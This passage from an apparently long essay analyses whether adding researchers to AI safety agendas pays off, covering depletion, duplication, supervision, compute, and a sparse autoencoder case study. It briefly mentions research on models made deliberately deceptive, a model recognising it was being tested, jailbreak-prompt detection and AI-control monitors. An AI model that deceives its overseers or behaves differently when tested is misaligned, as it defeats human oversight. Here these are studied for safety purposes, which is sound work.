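The next researcher should join Agenda 2, even though people on Agenda 1 achieve more on average. But the advantage is small. If a unit of progress on Agenda 2 were worth 20% less, the newcomer would add only 0.96 there and should join Agenda 1 instead. Someone who would be 30% more productive than a typical researcher on Agenda 1 but only typical on Agenda 2 should also join Agenda 1. And if λ were 0.5 on both, the newcomer would add only 0.75 on Agenda 2. Anyone arguing for the smaller agenda therefore has to argue that it is less crowded as measured by λ, which a low headcount doesn't establish.

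Often the funder has no figures for yearly progress, only a sense that one agenda is more promising. The rule still works if that sense is about k, the progress one person would make alone, adjusted for its value. When λ is the same on both agendas, the next researcher adds equally to each if:

N₁/N₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1 − λ))

If the first agenda is twice as promising in this sense and has 100 people, one more researcher adds the same to either agenda when the second has 25 people at λ = 0.5, about 42 at λ = 0.2, or only 6 at λ = 0.75. With logarithmic returns, the balance point is 50 people, provided headcount is a fair stand-in for total effort. So if the second agenda has ten people, the next researcher should join it at λ = 0.5 but should join the first at λ = 0.75.

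## Finding out why later researchers add less

A funder can estimate how fast returns are falling without knowing why, but the right remedy depends on the cause. Suppose a team doubles from ten people to twenty and its yearly progress rises by only 40%. The easy problems may be gone, or the ten new people may be less able than the first ten. The twenty may be repeating each other's experiments and rushing to publish first. Or they may be producing good results that nobody has time to read. Moving the whole team to a new agenda would help if the easy problems were gone, but not if the new people were less able.

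### Depletion

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from economics. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared how fast various products improved with how much research went into improving them. Their clearest case is the computer chip, on which the number of transistors has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. They estimated the number of researchers behind this by dividing the total relevant research spending of chip firms and equipment makers by the average pay of highly educated workers. Between 1971 and 2014 this estimate rose 18-fold while the doubling time stayed about the same, so by 2014 each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much to the next doubling as in 1971.

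Other products show the same pattern. In their 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they examined.

The figure of 18 depends on which research they counted. It drops to 8 if each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its semiconductor patents, and rises to about 350 if only Intel is included. Intel did 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its growth since then greatly overstates the industry's. A funder who judged an AI safety agenda by its fastest-growing lab would likewise overestimate how much the total research effort had grown.

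Whether later researchers add less also depends on the unit of progress. Bloom and colleagues count each doubling as the same amount of progress, and they admit that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip grew about 3 million times, so the average researcher added far more transistors at the end of that period than at the start. Moore's law is a warning for agendas where proportional improvement matters, such as halving the share of attacks a monitor misses. It is much weaker evidence that later researchers achieve less in absolute terms.

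Depletion also need not explain the whole 18-fold rise in researchers. Bloom and colleagues assumed that doubling the researchers doubles the output of ideas (λ = 1), partly because there should be less duplication when a workforce grows gradually. If λ were 0.5, 18 times as many people would provide only 4.2 times as much effective effort, and depletion would have to explain only that 4.2-fold increase. Chip research grew by about 7% a year, while McAleese estimated that technical AI safety grew by 21%, so crowding could well be a larger part of the problem in AI safety.

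*Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a reply published in the magazine Asterisk in 2025, objects that Bloom and colleagues measured ideas only indirectly, through things like crop yields, which also depend on whether anyone uses the ideas. If plant breeders produced better seeds every year but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stall and the breeders would look unproductive.

The reply relies on work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked census records of American firms to their patents. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was about 50% higher than in 1977, though the data are too noisy to be sure it rose. Firms also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Yet the stock market value of the average patent fell. Asterisk's explanation is that inventors are doing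 as well as ever, but markets have become worse at rewarding the firms with the best inventions.

So the dispute is largely about what to count as an idea. The point about unused seeds is good, but it applies less well to chips, because a transistor count measures what engineers managed to build. Patents are an imperfect measure too, since firms may patent more readily than they did in 1977.

Both sides could also be partly right. Fort and colleagues counted patents across a firm's whole business, so a firm that left a depleted line of research for a new one could keep up its rate. Intel may have done this, since semiconductors fell from 75% of its patents in 1970 to 8% in 2010. If topics become depleted but researchers who can switch between them stay productive, a funder should worry about depletion on one agenda without concluding that AI safety as a whole is running out of useful work.

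The reply also points to a different reason an agenda might seem stuck. Interpretability researchers could keep finding useful methods that AI companies don't adopt. The agenda would have plenty of problems left to work on, but AI would be no safer, and the next hire might do more good by getting existing methods into use.

A manager can recognise depletion by tracking how long the same experienced people take to produce results of similar value over several years, allowing for time they now spend managing others. If the results take longer and longer, even when few others are working on the same questions, the easy problems are probably gone. The remedy is then a connector or a different agenda.

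### Weaker entrants

Ekerdt and Wu think weaker recruits partly explain a decline that economists have blamed on depletion. In a paper forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*, they estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 52.6% between 1960 and 2021. Two drafts from 2024 put the fall since 1960 at 60% and 49%, so the estimate is only precise enough to say "about half".

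Researchers made up about 0.6% of the American labour force in 1960 and 1.4% in 2017. If the people best suited to research tend to go into it first, a larger share means hiring people who are less suited to it. Ekerdt and Wu attribute most of the fall to the expansion of college education, which made research careers possible for many more people.

Pay served as a proxy for ability, which could not be observed directly. People who left research had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers on the margin are weaker than average. Earnings among researchers also became more unequal, as we would expect if weaker people were joining strong ones.

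Test scores support the same conclusion. Scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had lower and more widely spread scores than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores showed no such change. Patent data also support it, though less clearly. Inventors who got their first patent in the 2010s received over 40% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year of the patent, but Ekerdt and Wu warn that differences in experience could explain part of that gap.

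Bloom and colleagues had tried to allow for weaker recruits by dividing research spending by average pay. They reasoned that less talented researchers earn less, so this would give them less weight. Ekerdt and Wu object that weaker recruits also pull down the average pay. Spending and pay fall together, so the result is close to the original headcount.

After adjusting for ability, Ekerdt and Wu say, the fall in research productivity is half of what earlier work had found. The number of American researchers rose about sixfold from 1960 to 2017 while productivity growth stayed roughly flat, so each researcher seemed to achieve about a sixth as much. If average ability halved, the 2017 workforce was equivalent to only three times the 1960 one, and a researcher of constant ability achieved about a third as much. That is still a large decline, and depletion and crowding could account for much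 of it.

Ekerdt and Wu call the loss from weaker recruits transitional because it depends on the share of workers who do research. Once that share stops rising, researchers' average ability stays at its lower level, even if the number of researchers keeps growing with the population. Duplication depends on the number of researchers, so it can keep growing after the share levels off.

The finding that ability halved covers a whole country over six decades, and there is little reason to expect the same figure in AI safety. The field has about 600 technical FTEs, a tiny fraction of the people who could do the work. A training programme can double its intake without lowering its standards if it also reaches twice as many strong applicants, and better pay and more prestige might even raise average ability. The feedback yams cited from mentors of MATS's largest cohort so far is weak evidence that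 this can happen.

A manager should compare new recruits with earlier ones at the same stage, on work of similar difficulty. If the newcomers do worse while experienced colleagues are as productive as before, selection or training is the likely problem. Moving the newcomers to another agenda won't help much, since someone who struggles to design an experiment on AI control will probably struggle to design one on interpretability too.

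### Duplication and races

Even able researchers with plenty of good problems can duplicate each other's work. If each researcher picks one experiment at random from a list of 20 equally promising ones, without telling the others, ten researchers would run about 8 different experiments and twenty would run about 13. Doubling the number of researchers adds only about 60% more distinct results, even though the twenty could run all 20 experiments by dividing up the list.

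Races do a different kind of damage because they lower the quality of even the winner's work. Hill and Stein (2025) studied this in *Race to the Bottom*, using structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules and deposit them in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank. The database includes objective measures of each structure's quality, which few other sciences have.

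In their model, a scientist decides when to publish. Taking longer improves the work but gives rivals more time to publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so scientists in the model rush those projects most and do them worst. In the data, as predicted, structures with higher potential attracted more competition, and scientists finished them faster and to a lower standard.

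Important structures might also be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein looked separately at scientists whose jobs made them care less about publishing first. The pattern was weaker among them, which suggests that competition caused at least part of it. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the low-quality structures has cost $1.5 to $8.8 billion since 1971.

If the same thing happens in AI safety, the agenda that funders find most promising will tend to have the most rushed work, and adding another team could make the rushing worse. The damage would also be hard to see in a count of papers. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same field, found that teams beaten to a discovery were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and when they do publish, two papers report roughly one discovery.

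Some duplication is worthwhile because a second team can catch the first team's errors. AI safety has nothing like the Protein Data Bank's quality scores, so an independent repeat may be one of the few ways to discover that a rushed result is wrong. But teams would learn more from a planned check than from duplicating each other's work by accident.

The clearest sign of this problem is that people learn about each other's projects only when the results appear. Other signs are near-identical papers published a few weeks apart, secrecy about plans, and hurried papers that need correcting later. Inside one organisation, a research lead can fix much of this by keeping a shared list of planned experiments and assigning each one. Between organisations, teams can exchange plans early and agree to publish together. A funder can stagger its grants, or tell applicants that finishing second with more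 careful work won't count against them.

### Crowded attention

Researchers also have to read each other's work, and their reading time doesn't grow with the number of papers. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) argue that too many papers can therefore slow a field down. Overloaded readers and reviewers judge a new paper by its relation to famous ones, so authors learn to stay close to those. New ideas also arrive so quickly that none gets enough attention to spread through the field.

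They tested this on about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014, in 241 subjects, and found large differences between small and large fields:

| Papers published in the field that year | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Share of new papers that reach the level of the most disruptive 5% overall | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |

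A paper counts as disruptive if later authors tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. Citations also became more concentrated. As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%. The list of the 50 most-cited papers changed less from year to year in large fields. Even veteran researchers cited the famous papers more as their field grew, so newcomers' habits can't explain the whole pattern.

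It is less clear that field size causes all this. Large fields are often old, and a young field may explore widely, settle on a productive set of ideas and then grow because of them. Chu and Evans consider this possibility in the supplement to *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. They found an effect of size beyond the effect of time, but could not rule this explanation out.

Citations are also an uncertain guide to progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology was published in 1976 and has ranked first every year since 1982, yet Chu and Evans concede that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant.

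AI safety is still near the small end of their range. Silva counted 1,282 safety papers for 2025, and in fields of about that size, almost half of new papers were disruptive. At its latest growth rate, though, the count would pass 10,000 in under three years. Safety researchers also have to keep up with machine learning in general, where their work competes for readers with far more papers. So crowded attention probably explains little of any fall in returns on a single safety agenda so far, but it could become important quickly.

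A manager might notice that researchers are repeating published work because they never saw it, or that good results go unused while every new project starts from the same few papers. Another person running experiments would then add to the results researchers have to keep up with. Someone who reads widely, writes reviews and tells teams which results matter to them might contribute more. Chu and Evans also suggest that institutions reward fewer, deeper papers and that leading journals publish more work that doesn't build on the same familiar papers.

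### Soviet mathematicians in the United States

Most of these studies share a weakness. Researchers choose their fields, so a crowded field differs from an empty one in more than headcount. Ideally, someone would send many experienced researchers into some specialties and not others, for reasons unrelated to how promising the specialties were.

The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to being an experiment in adding researchers to a field. More than a thousand Soviet mathematicians emigrated, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Soviet mathematicians had worked largely in isolation from the West and had concentrated on different specialties, so their arrival increased competition far more in some parts of American mathematics than in others.

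Borjas and Doran (2012) used this difference in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. They compared the specialties in each American's earlier papers with those in which Soviet mathematicians had published. The greater the overlap, the more exposed the American was to the newcomers, so two people in the same department could have very different exposure. They then tracked what the more exposed and less exposed Americans published before and after the Soviets arrived.

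The Americans with the most overlap became less productive than those with little. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The newcomers' own work roughly made up for the lost American output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that total output grew much. This is surprising because the newcomers brought a large body of mathematics that was unfamiliar to the Americans in those specialties, yet anything the Americans learned from them did not outweigh the effects of competition.

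Part of what Borjas and Doran measured was competition for university posts and journal space, so the marginal return may not have been as close to zero as it first appears. The number of jobs for mathematicians in American universities could not grow quickly. Suppose there are 100 posts and newcomers take ten of them. If everyone is equally productive, total output stays the same because no more people have time to do research. The original group's output falls by 10%, even though no one has run out of problems or duplicated anyone's work. Leading journals also had limited space, so one more Soviet paper could mean one fewer American paper. The results therefore can't show how much a mathematician in a newly created post would have added.

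McAleese estimates that the number of technical FTEs in AI safety doubled between 2022 and 2025, which required new funding. When a funder pays for a new position, nobody has to leave to make room, so the losses should be smaller than in American mathematics. There may still be some losses, because the new person may work on the same problems as existing researchers and compete for the same readers.

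A candidate applying for an existing vacancy is much more like the Soviet mathematicians, since getting the job means someone else doesn't. This is common because the field adds far fewer technical posts each year than there are people finishing fellowships. Growth in posts and funding therefore makes the mathematicians' experience a poor guide for a funder creating a post, but it is still a fairly good guide for many applicants.

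Borjas and Doran's measure of exposure may be more useful to a team lead than the size of the effect they found. Before hiring, the lead can compare a candidate's past work and planned experiments with those of the people already on the agenda. Of two equally able candidates, the one with less overlap is less likely to repeat a colleague's work and more likely to bring methods the team lacks.

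## Checking what else is scarce: supervision, coordination and computing power

A new researcher may add little to an agenda that still has plenty of good problems, because something else they need is missing. Suppose a team has ten supervisors who can each guide five people, and nobody can do useful work without guidance. Fifty researchers take up all the supervisors' time, so the 51st is idle until an eleventh supervisor arrives. With N researchers and S supervisors, yearly progress is whichever is smaller, N or 5S:

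progress = min(N, 5S)

Economists call this fixed proportions. With ten supervisors, the 50th researcher adds 1 unit and the 51st adds nothing, although the problems haven't changed. An eleventh supervisor adds nothing to a team of 50 researchers but adds 5 units to a team of 55.

Real supervisors can usually take on a sixth person by giving everyone a little less time, so the return falls gradually over several hires. But the example shows how easily a shortage of supervisors can be mistaken for crowding. If the team grew from 50 to 100 researchers with no new supervisors, its progress wouldn't rise at all. An analyst who knew only the headcount would estimate λ = 0 and might advise everyone to leave a good agenda.

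### Supervision

In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS, which published the results in 2026 as an update to the report by yams and colleagues. The interviewees came from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks, government bodies and funders, and most of the questions were about technical safety. Teichman summarised impressions and did not count how many people held each view. MATS chose the organisations and trains the people they hire, so it has some stake in the answers.

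The main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others. Money alone doesn't fix this, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many people before the quality of the mentoring drops. An organisation that grows too fast overloads the senior researchers it already has.

Organisations respond by hiring very selectively. They look for people who need little supervision, because a weak hire uses up supervision time that a better one could have had. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they know. Fellowships let them observe people at length, but interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

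The marginal return can depend on whether the new researcher needs guidance. On the team with ten fully occupied supervisors, a 51st researcher who can work alone still adds 1 unit, but one who needs guidance adds nothing and may lower total progress by taking supervisors' time from the other 50.

By contrast, a few larger organisations had room for more people, but internal rules on headcount kept them from hiring. Another researcher there could probably have been productive straight away.

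The shortage of supervisors looks severe compared with the number of trainees. At five people per supervisor, 2,000 new fellows would need 400 supervisors, about two-thirds of the technical FTEs McAleese counted in 2025. Supervisors also take years to develop, mostly under other supervisors. A lead who never takes on anyone junior saves time now but may have nobody to promote later, unless AI has taken over the junior work by then.

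### What a manager is worth

yams's estimate that a manager is worth 2.5 to 5 employees rests on sharing credit for the five to ten people the manager makes room for. They could not have joined without the manager, and the manager would have had nobody to manage without them, so each side gets half. Game theorists would get the same split from the Shapley value, which averages what a person adds over every order in which the group could have assembled.

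A team lead can't use shared credit to work out how much total progress would rise. If five researchers are already on the payroll and idle for lack of a manager, hiring the manager adds all 5 units, twice what yams's method gives. If the team must hire the five as well, it pays six salaries for 5 units, and the field loses what all six would have done elsewhere. Suppose that is 0.6 units for each researcher and 1 for the manager, a former researcher. The field then gains 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 unit. On an agenda that already has 100 people and a λ of 0.5, the five would add only about 2.5 units, so the field would lose about 1.5 units.

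Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, gives another estimate. Research managers there coach the scholars, while outside mentors guide the research. Scholars estimate that this coaching helps them get 18% more done, so a manager with six scholars adds about as much as one extra scholar (6 × 0.18 = 1.08). Filan finds it plausible but not obvious that these numbers can be taken at face value, and the scholars are guessing how much they would have done without the coaching.

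At 18% per person, a manager would need about 14 people to be worth 2.5 employees and 28 to be worth 5. yams's figures therefore depend almost entirely on the manager enabling the team to hire people it otherwise couldn't. A team that could hire those people without the manager should expect a value closer to Filan's estimate.

Anthropic's interpretability team expected a lack of managers to limit its growth in 2024. That April, Olah, Carter and colleagues (2024) reported in *Circuits Updates* that the team had 17 people and had hired ten during 2023, and estimated that the whole field of mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time posts. In an advert from that time, *Team Manager, Interpretability*, the company said its three subteams would need more help managing people and projects as they grew.

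The team's position had changed by January 2026, when Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Manager, Interpretability* stated that the team had no open posts for research managers but was hiring engineers and scientists. It gave no reason, though the team may have found its managers or promoted them from within. The team still wanted to hear from good candidates, but a funder who relied on the 2024 statement could have spent two years training managers for posts that no longer existed.

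This is consistent with the shortage that MATS found a few months earlier. The managers in Anthropic's advert look after people, hire and run projects, while a separate research lead guides the science. A team can have enough managers and still lack senior researchers who can tell a junior colleague which experiment to run.

### Coordination

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He called this rule, known as Brooks's law, an outrageous oversimplification. Newcomers slow the project because experienced staff have to stop work to train them, and someone has to divide up the tasks again. There are also more people to keep informed. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so growing from 10 people to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

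Suppose each person produces 1 unit a year, and keeping each pair in touch costs 0.02 units. The nth person then adds 1 − 0.02 × (n − 1):

| People | Pairs | Total progress | The last person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9.1 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 300 | 19 | 0.52 |
| 51 | 1,275 | 25.5 | 0 |
| 75 | 2,775 | 19.5 | −0.48 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1 | −0.98 |

The 51st person adds nothing because their 50 new pairs cost exactly as much as they produce. After that, each newcomer lowers total progress.

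The turning point depends entirely on the invented figure for how much work each pair loses to coordination. At 0.002 units per pair, it would come at the 501st person. A figure of 0.02 is high for a team of this size, because in a 40-hour week it means each person spends 24 minutes coordinating with each colleague, or 20 hours in total in a team of 51.

Most teams would avoid this by splitting into smaller groups. Fifty people in ten groups of five form only 100 pairs, or 145 if the ten group leaders also keep in touch with one another. Total progress is then 47.1 units instead of 25.5, and a 51st person who joins one of the groups adds 0.9. Splitting works if the groups can pursue separate questions, such as testing different monitors for AI control, but much less well if all 50 people are building one shared tool. Groups that seldom talk are also more likely to duplicate each other's work.

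Research in Italian universities seems to fit the picture of small, separate groups. Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2012), in *Revisiting size effects in higher education research productivity*, examined 183 scientific fields at 77 universities from 2004 to 2008. For each field, they compared the number of staff at a university with its citations per staff member, adjusted for subject and year. They set aside 59 fields in which unusually productive or inactive scientists were concentrated in universities of a particular size, because differences in ability could have been mistaken for an effect of size.

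In 106 of the remaining 124 fields, they found no significant link between size and productivity, which they interpreted as constant returns. In the other 18, larger groups did better. No field showed significantly decreasing returns. Some of the 18 may be false positives. The test would be expected to produce about 12 by chance across 124 fields, though roughly half of those should have shown decreasing returns.

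Abramo and colleagues' explanation is that most scientific papers have only a few authors, and often just one or two of them belong to the same university and field. Adding a colleague in the same department therefore creates little extra coordination.

However, their results are a poor guide to a team of 50. An average field had about 216 scientists nationwide. Spread over 40 universities, that is five or six at each, and the pair-cost model predicts hardly any loss at that size. The study also can't show whether a whole agenda is crowded, because it compared universities within a field and did not follow a field as it grew.

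Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the funding and output of 12,720 researchers in Québec. In the natural sciences and engineering, researchers with twice the funding published only about 25% more articles. They suggest that larger projects may need more coordination, and that winning more money takes more time on applications. But when they removed 60 outliers from the 3,142 researchers in those fields, the figure rose to about 90%, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. This is at most a weak reason to fund a new supervisor with a small group before enlarging the group that already has the most money.

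### Computing power

Researchers who run experiments on AI models also need computing power, or compute. The amount needed varies widely between agendas. A theorist may need almost none, while Olah and colleagues noted that sparse coding can take a lot on larger models.

If a team's compute is fixed, each new person leaves less for the others. Suppose yearly progress is proportional to √(N × C), where C is compute. Doubling both people and compute doubles progress, but doubling only the people raises it by 41%, the same as when λ = 0.5, even though nobody is duplicating anyone's work. Under this formula, a team makes the most progress when it spends equally on people and compute, so one that spends nine-tenths of its budget on salaries would gain more from buying compute than from hiring.

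Academics have the least computing power. According to a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run most AI work) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

Trainees in safety programmes have larger computing budgets, which rose quickly during 2026. MATS offered each summer fellow $12,000 for 12 weeks, or about $4,300 a month. It offered $8,000 a month in autumn, and for winter 2027 it offers up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks, two and a half times a fellow's living stipend. Anthropic's 2026 fellowship provides about $15,000 a month for computing, though fellows mostly use open models and public services instead of the company's internal systems.

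Researchers inside the AI companies can use far more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using over $600 of AI agents' work a day, at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile over $7,000. Over 21 working days, that is about $12,600 and $147,000. The value of the agents' work a typical researcher there uses is thus about as much as a well-funded fellow has for all computing. The figures cover OpenAI's whole research organisation, and its safety researchers may have more or less.

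Safety teams inside a company also compete for chips with everyone else there. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. When work helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so both shares are low estimates. The company published them in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

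A 6% share of compute doesn't necessarily mean that safety researchers are short of it. If they make up 4% of the research staff, they have more compute each than their colleagues do. We can't tell from the available staff numbers whether they do. In Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the data firm Glass.ai estimated that Anthropic had 119 safety staff, but Anthropic objected that this was materially too low.

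OpenAI's former Superalignment team is a clearer case of a shortage. In 2023 the company promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Quartz's *OpenAI didn't keep promises made to its AI safety team, report says* cites unnamed people familiar with the team, who said that it never came close to getting that much, that company leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more GPUs, and that it had to give up more ambitious research. If that account is right, adding another experimenter would mostly have lengthened the team's wait for GPUs.

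Outside funders can't fix such a shortage by paying for a research post, because company leaders decide who gets the chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models that decision as a choice between taking extra safety compute from customers and taking it from the research that makes models more capable. Slowing that research also delays better models for customers, so which option sacrifices less depends partly on how much compute customers would gain once the research is finished. Gan's scenario starts with 5% of compute going to safety, which Gan assumed rather than measured.

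Compute can sometimes replace a new researcher. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety problem. The agents closed 97% of a performance gap using about $18,000 of compute, slightly more than one month of the largest MATS budget. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week. The problem had a numerical score, which suits AI agents but which much safety research lacks. When a problem has such a score, a lead should compare the cost of a new hire with the cost of running more agents.

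### Telling a missing input from a worked-out agenda

A team short of supervisors looks much like a team that has run out of good problems if the lead only counts results per person. The lead can start to tell them apart by asking people what they spent the past month waiting for.

| What people wait for | What is probably scarce | What to try before hiring another researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on their plans and results | Supervision | Hire or promote a supervisor, or take only people who can work alone |
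| Meetings, or someone else's part of a project | Time, because of coordination | Split the team into smaller groups |
| Their turn on the GPUs | Compute | Buy more, or choose cheaper experiments |
| An idea worth testing | Good problems | Bring in a connector, or consider another agenda |

A long list of experiments that nobody has had time to run is weak evidence of a missing input, because most of them may not be worth running. A more useful test is to compare the best experiment on the list with the best ones the team ran a year or two ago. If it looks just as valuable, the agenda probably still has good problems to work on.

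A small trial gives better evidence than asking. For three months, the lead could give a few randomly chosen researchers twice the usual supervision or compute, without hiring anyone. If they get clearly more done than their colleagues, that input was scarce, and the lead can compare the cost of providing more of it with the cost of a new researcher. If the extra support makes no difference, depletion becomes the more likely explanation.

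The trial can mislead when two things are scarce at once. If a team lacks both supervisors and GPUs, adding only one of them may not speed up its progress. For example, an eleventh supervisor wouldn't help 55 researchers who had only enough compute for 50. Before concluding that the agenda is exhausted, the lead should give a few people more of everything at once.

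## Judging whether an agenda is crowded: sparse autoencoders

In 2024, much of the interpretability field was working on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). By the end of 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which had both invested heavily in SAEs, were prioritizing other work. Too many people may have joined, or the method may have had a flaw that would have limited progress regardless of how many people worked on it. The difference matters to a funder because crowding is a reason to spread hires out, while a flawed method is a reason to fund a different one.

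### What a sparse autoencoder does

Each layer of a language model turns every word, or piece of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers. Many of these numbers come from neurons, the network's basic computing units. In an early image model, researchers found a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, although they had hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept.

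Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains superposition, the theory that gained acceptance. A network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron stood for one, so it uses combinations of neurons to represent more. Neuron A at half strength with neuron B off might mean "dog", while A at full strength with B at half might mean "apple".

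An SAE is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. They run a large amount of text through the language model and record the numbers at one layer. The SAE converts each recorded list into a much longer one, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from it. In a simple version, training makes this sum as small as possible:

reconstruction error + α × number of nonzero entries

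Researchers call each entry in the long list a feature. They label it, often with help from another AI model, by reading the passages that make it active. The constant α sets the balance between accuracy and simplicity. When α is too low, many features are active on every word and few have a clear meaning, but setting it too high makes the SAE lose information that the language model was using.

Safety researchers hoped to find a feature that reliably tracked deception, so that a developer could watch it and catch the model misleading people.

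### From a toy model to a popular agenda

In October 2023, Anthropic's researchers extracted many readable features from a single-layer language model (*Transformer Circuits Thread*). In May 2024 they did the same with Claude 3 Sonnet, a model already used in real applications. They found features related to deception and bioweapons (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). When they artificially strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot kept talking about the bridge.

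Google DeepMind's interpretability team had two main goals, to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Tens of millions of dollars went into mechanistic interpretability, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. Arb Research estimated that 50 to 100 FTEs worked on sparse coding alone in 2025, at least as many as were estimated for all of mechanistic interpretability in April 2024. The two estimates used different methods, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate, but the agenda clearly grew fast.

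### The comparison with a simple baseline

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing whether SAEs could at least roughly match existing methods on a useful task. The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the detectors' training data. SAEs seemed well suited to this because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training prompts.

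For comparison they used a linear probe, a much simpler tool. It learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each number in the model's activity, then adds the weighted numbers into one score. They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and ran the final test on 3,850.

| Detector | Prompts like those in training | Final test with new jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Perfect | Nearly perfect (0.999) |
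| One SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training prompts | Worse than the probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Clearly worse than the probe |

The score of 0.999 is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5.

Further training on chat data closed only about half of the SAEs' gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity. In the final test, this probe scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe on the original activity, which suggests that the SAE had lost some information the task required.

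In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues came closer to measuring the marginal return on a method. They combined SAEs with simple baselines to see whether a researcher who already had the simple tools would gain from adding SAEs. SAEs beat the baselines on some datasets, but adding them brought no consistent improvement.

Other groups reported similarly disappointing results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs can learn different features from the same data, which casts doubt on the idea that the features are the model's real concepts. Astral Codex Ten describes a similar problem, in which different teams produced conflicting maps of the same model.

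Smith and colleagues said that their own result alone would not have made them change course. They gave more weight to the combination of several negative results and a lack of convincing positive ones, reasoning that it shouldn't take so long to find a task that a major advance does well. They stopped prioritizing basic SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

### The case for keeping SAEs

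Smith and colleagues at DeepMind still thought SAEs had some use. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples, so it can find things a researcher did not know to look for. In their experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets.

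SAEs have also had some practical successes. Researchers at Anthropic found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biological misuse. In October 2025, Goodfire published work on using SAEs to detect personal data in production at the technology company Rakuten, though Goodfire has a commercial interest in such results. DeepMind didn't drop SAEs. In January 2026, the interpretability platform Neuronpedia was featuring Gemma Scope 2, the successor to DeepMind's earlier collection of SAEs.

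This is decent evidence for keeping SAEs as a tool, but much weaker evidence for having 50 to 100 people work on them, because that much effort made most sense when SAEs looked like they might transform the field.

### Where the researchers went

DeepMind's team planned to compare models before and after training, study models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and interpret models that reason at length. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* set out a broader change. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models, and would instead choose problems that matter for safety and suit its skills, measuring progress on concrete tasks. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested, in which simple adjustments to the model's internal activity had worked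 better than more complex methods.

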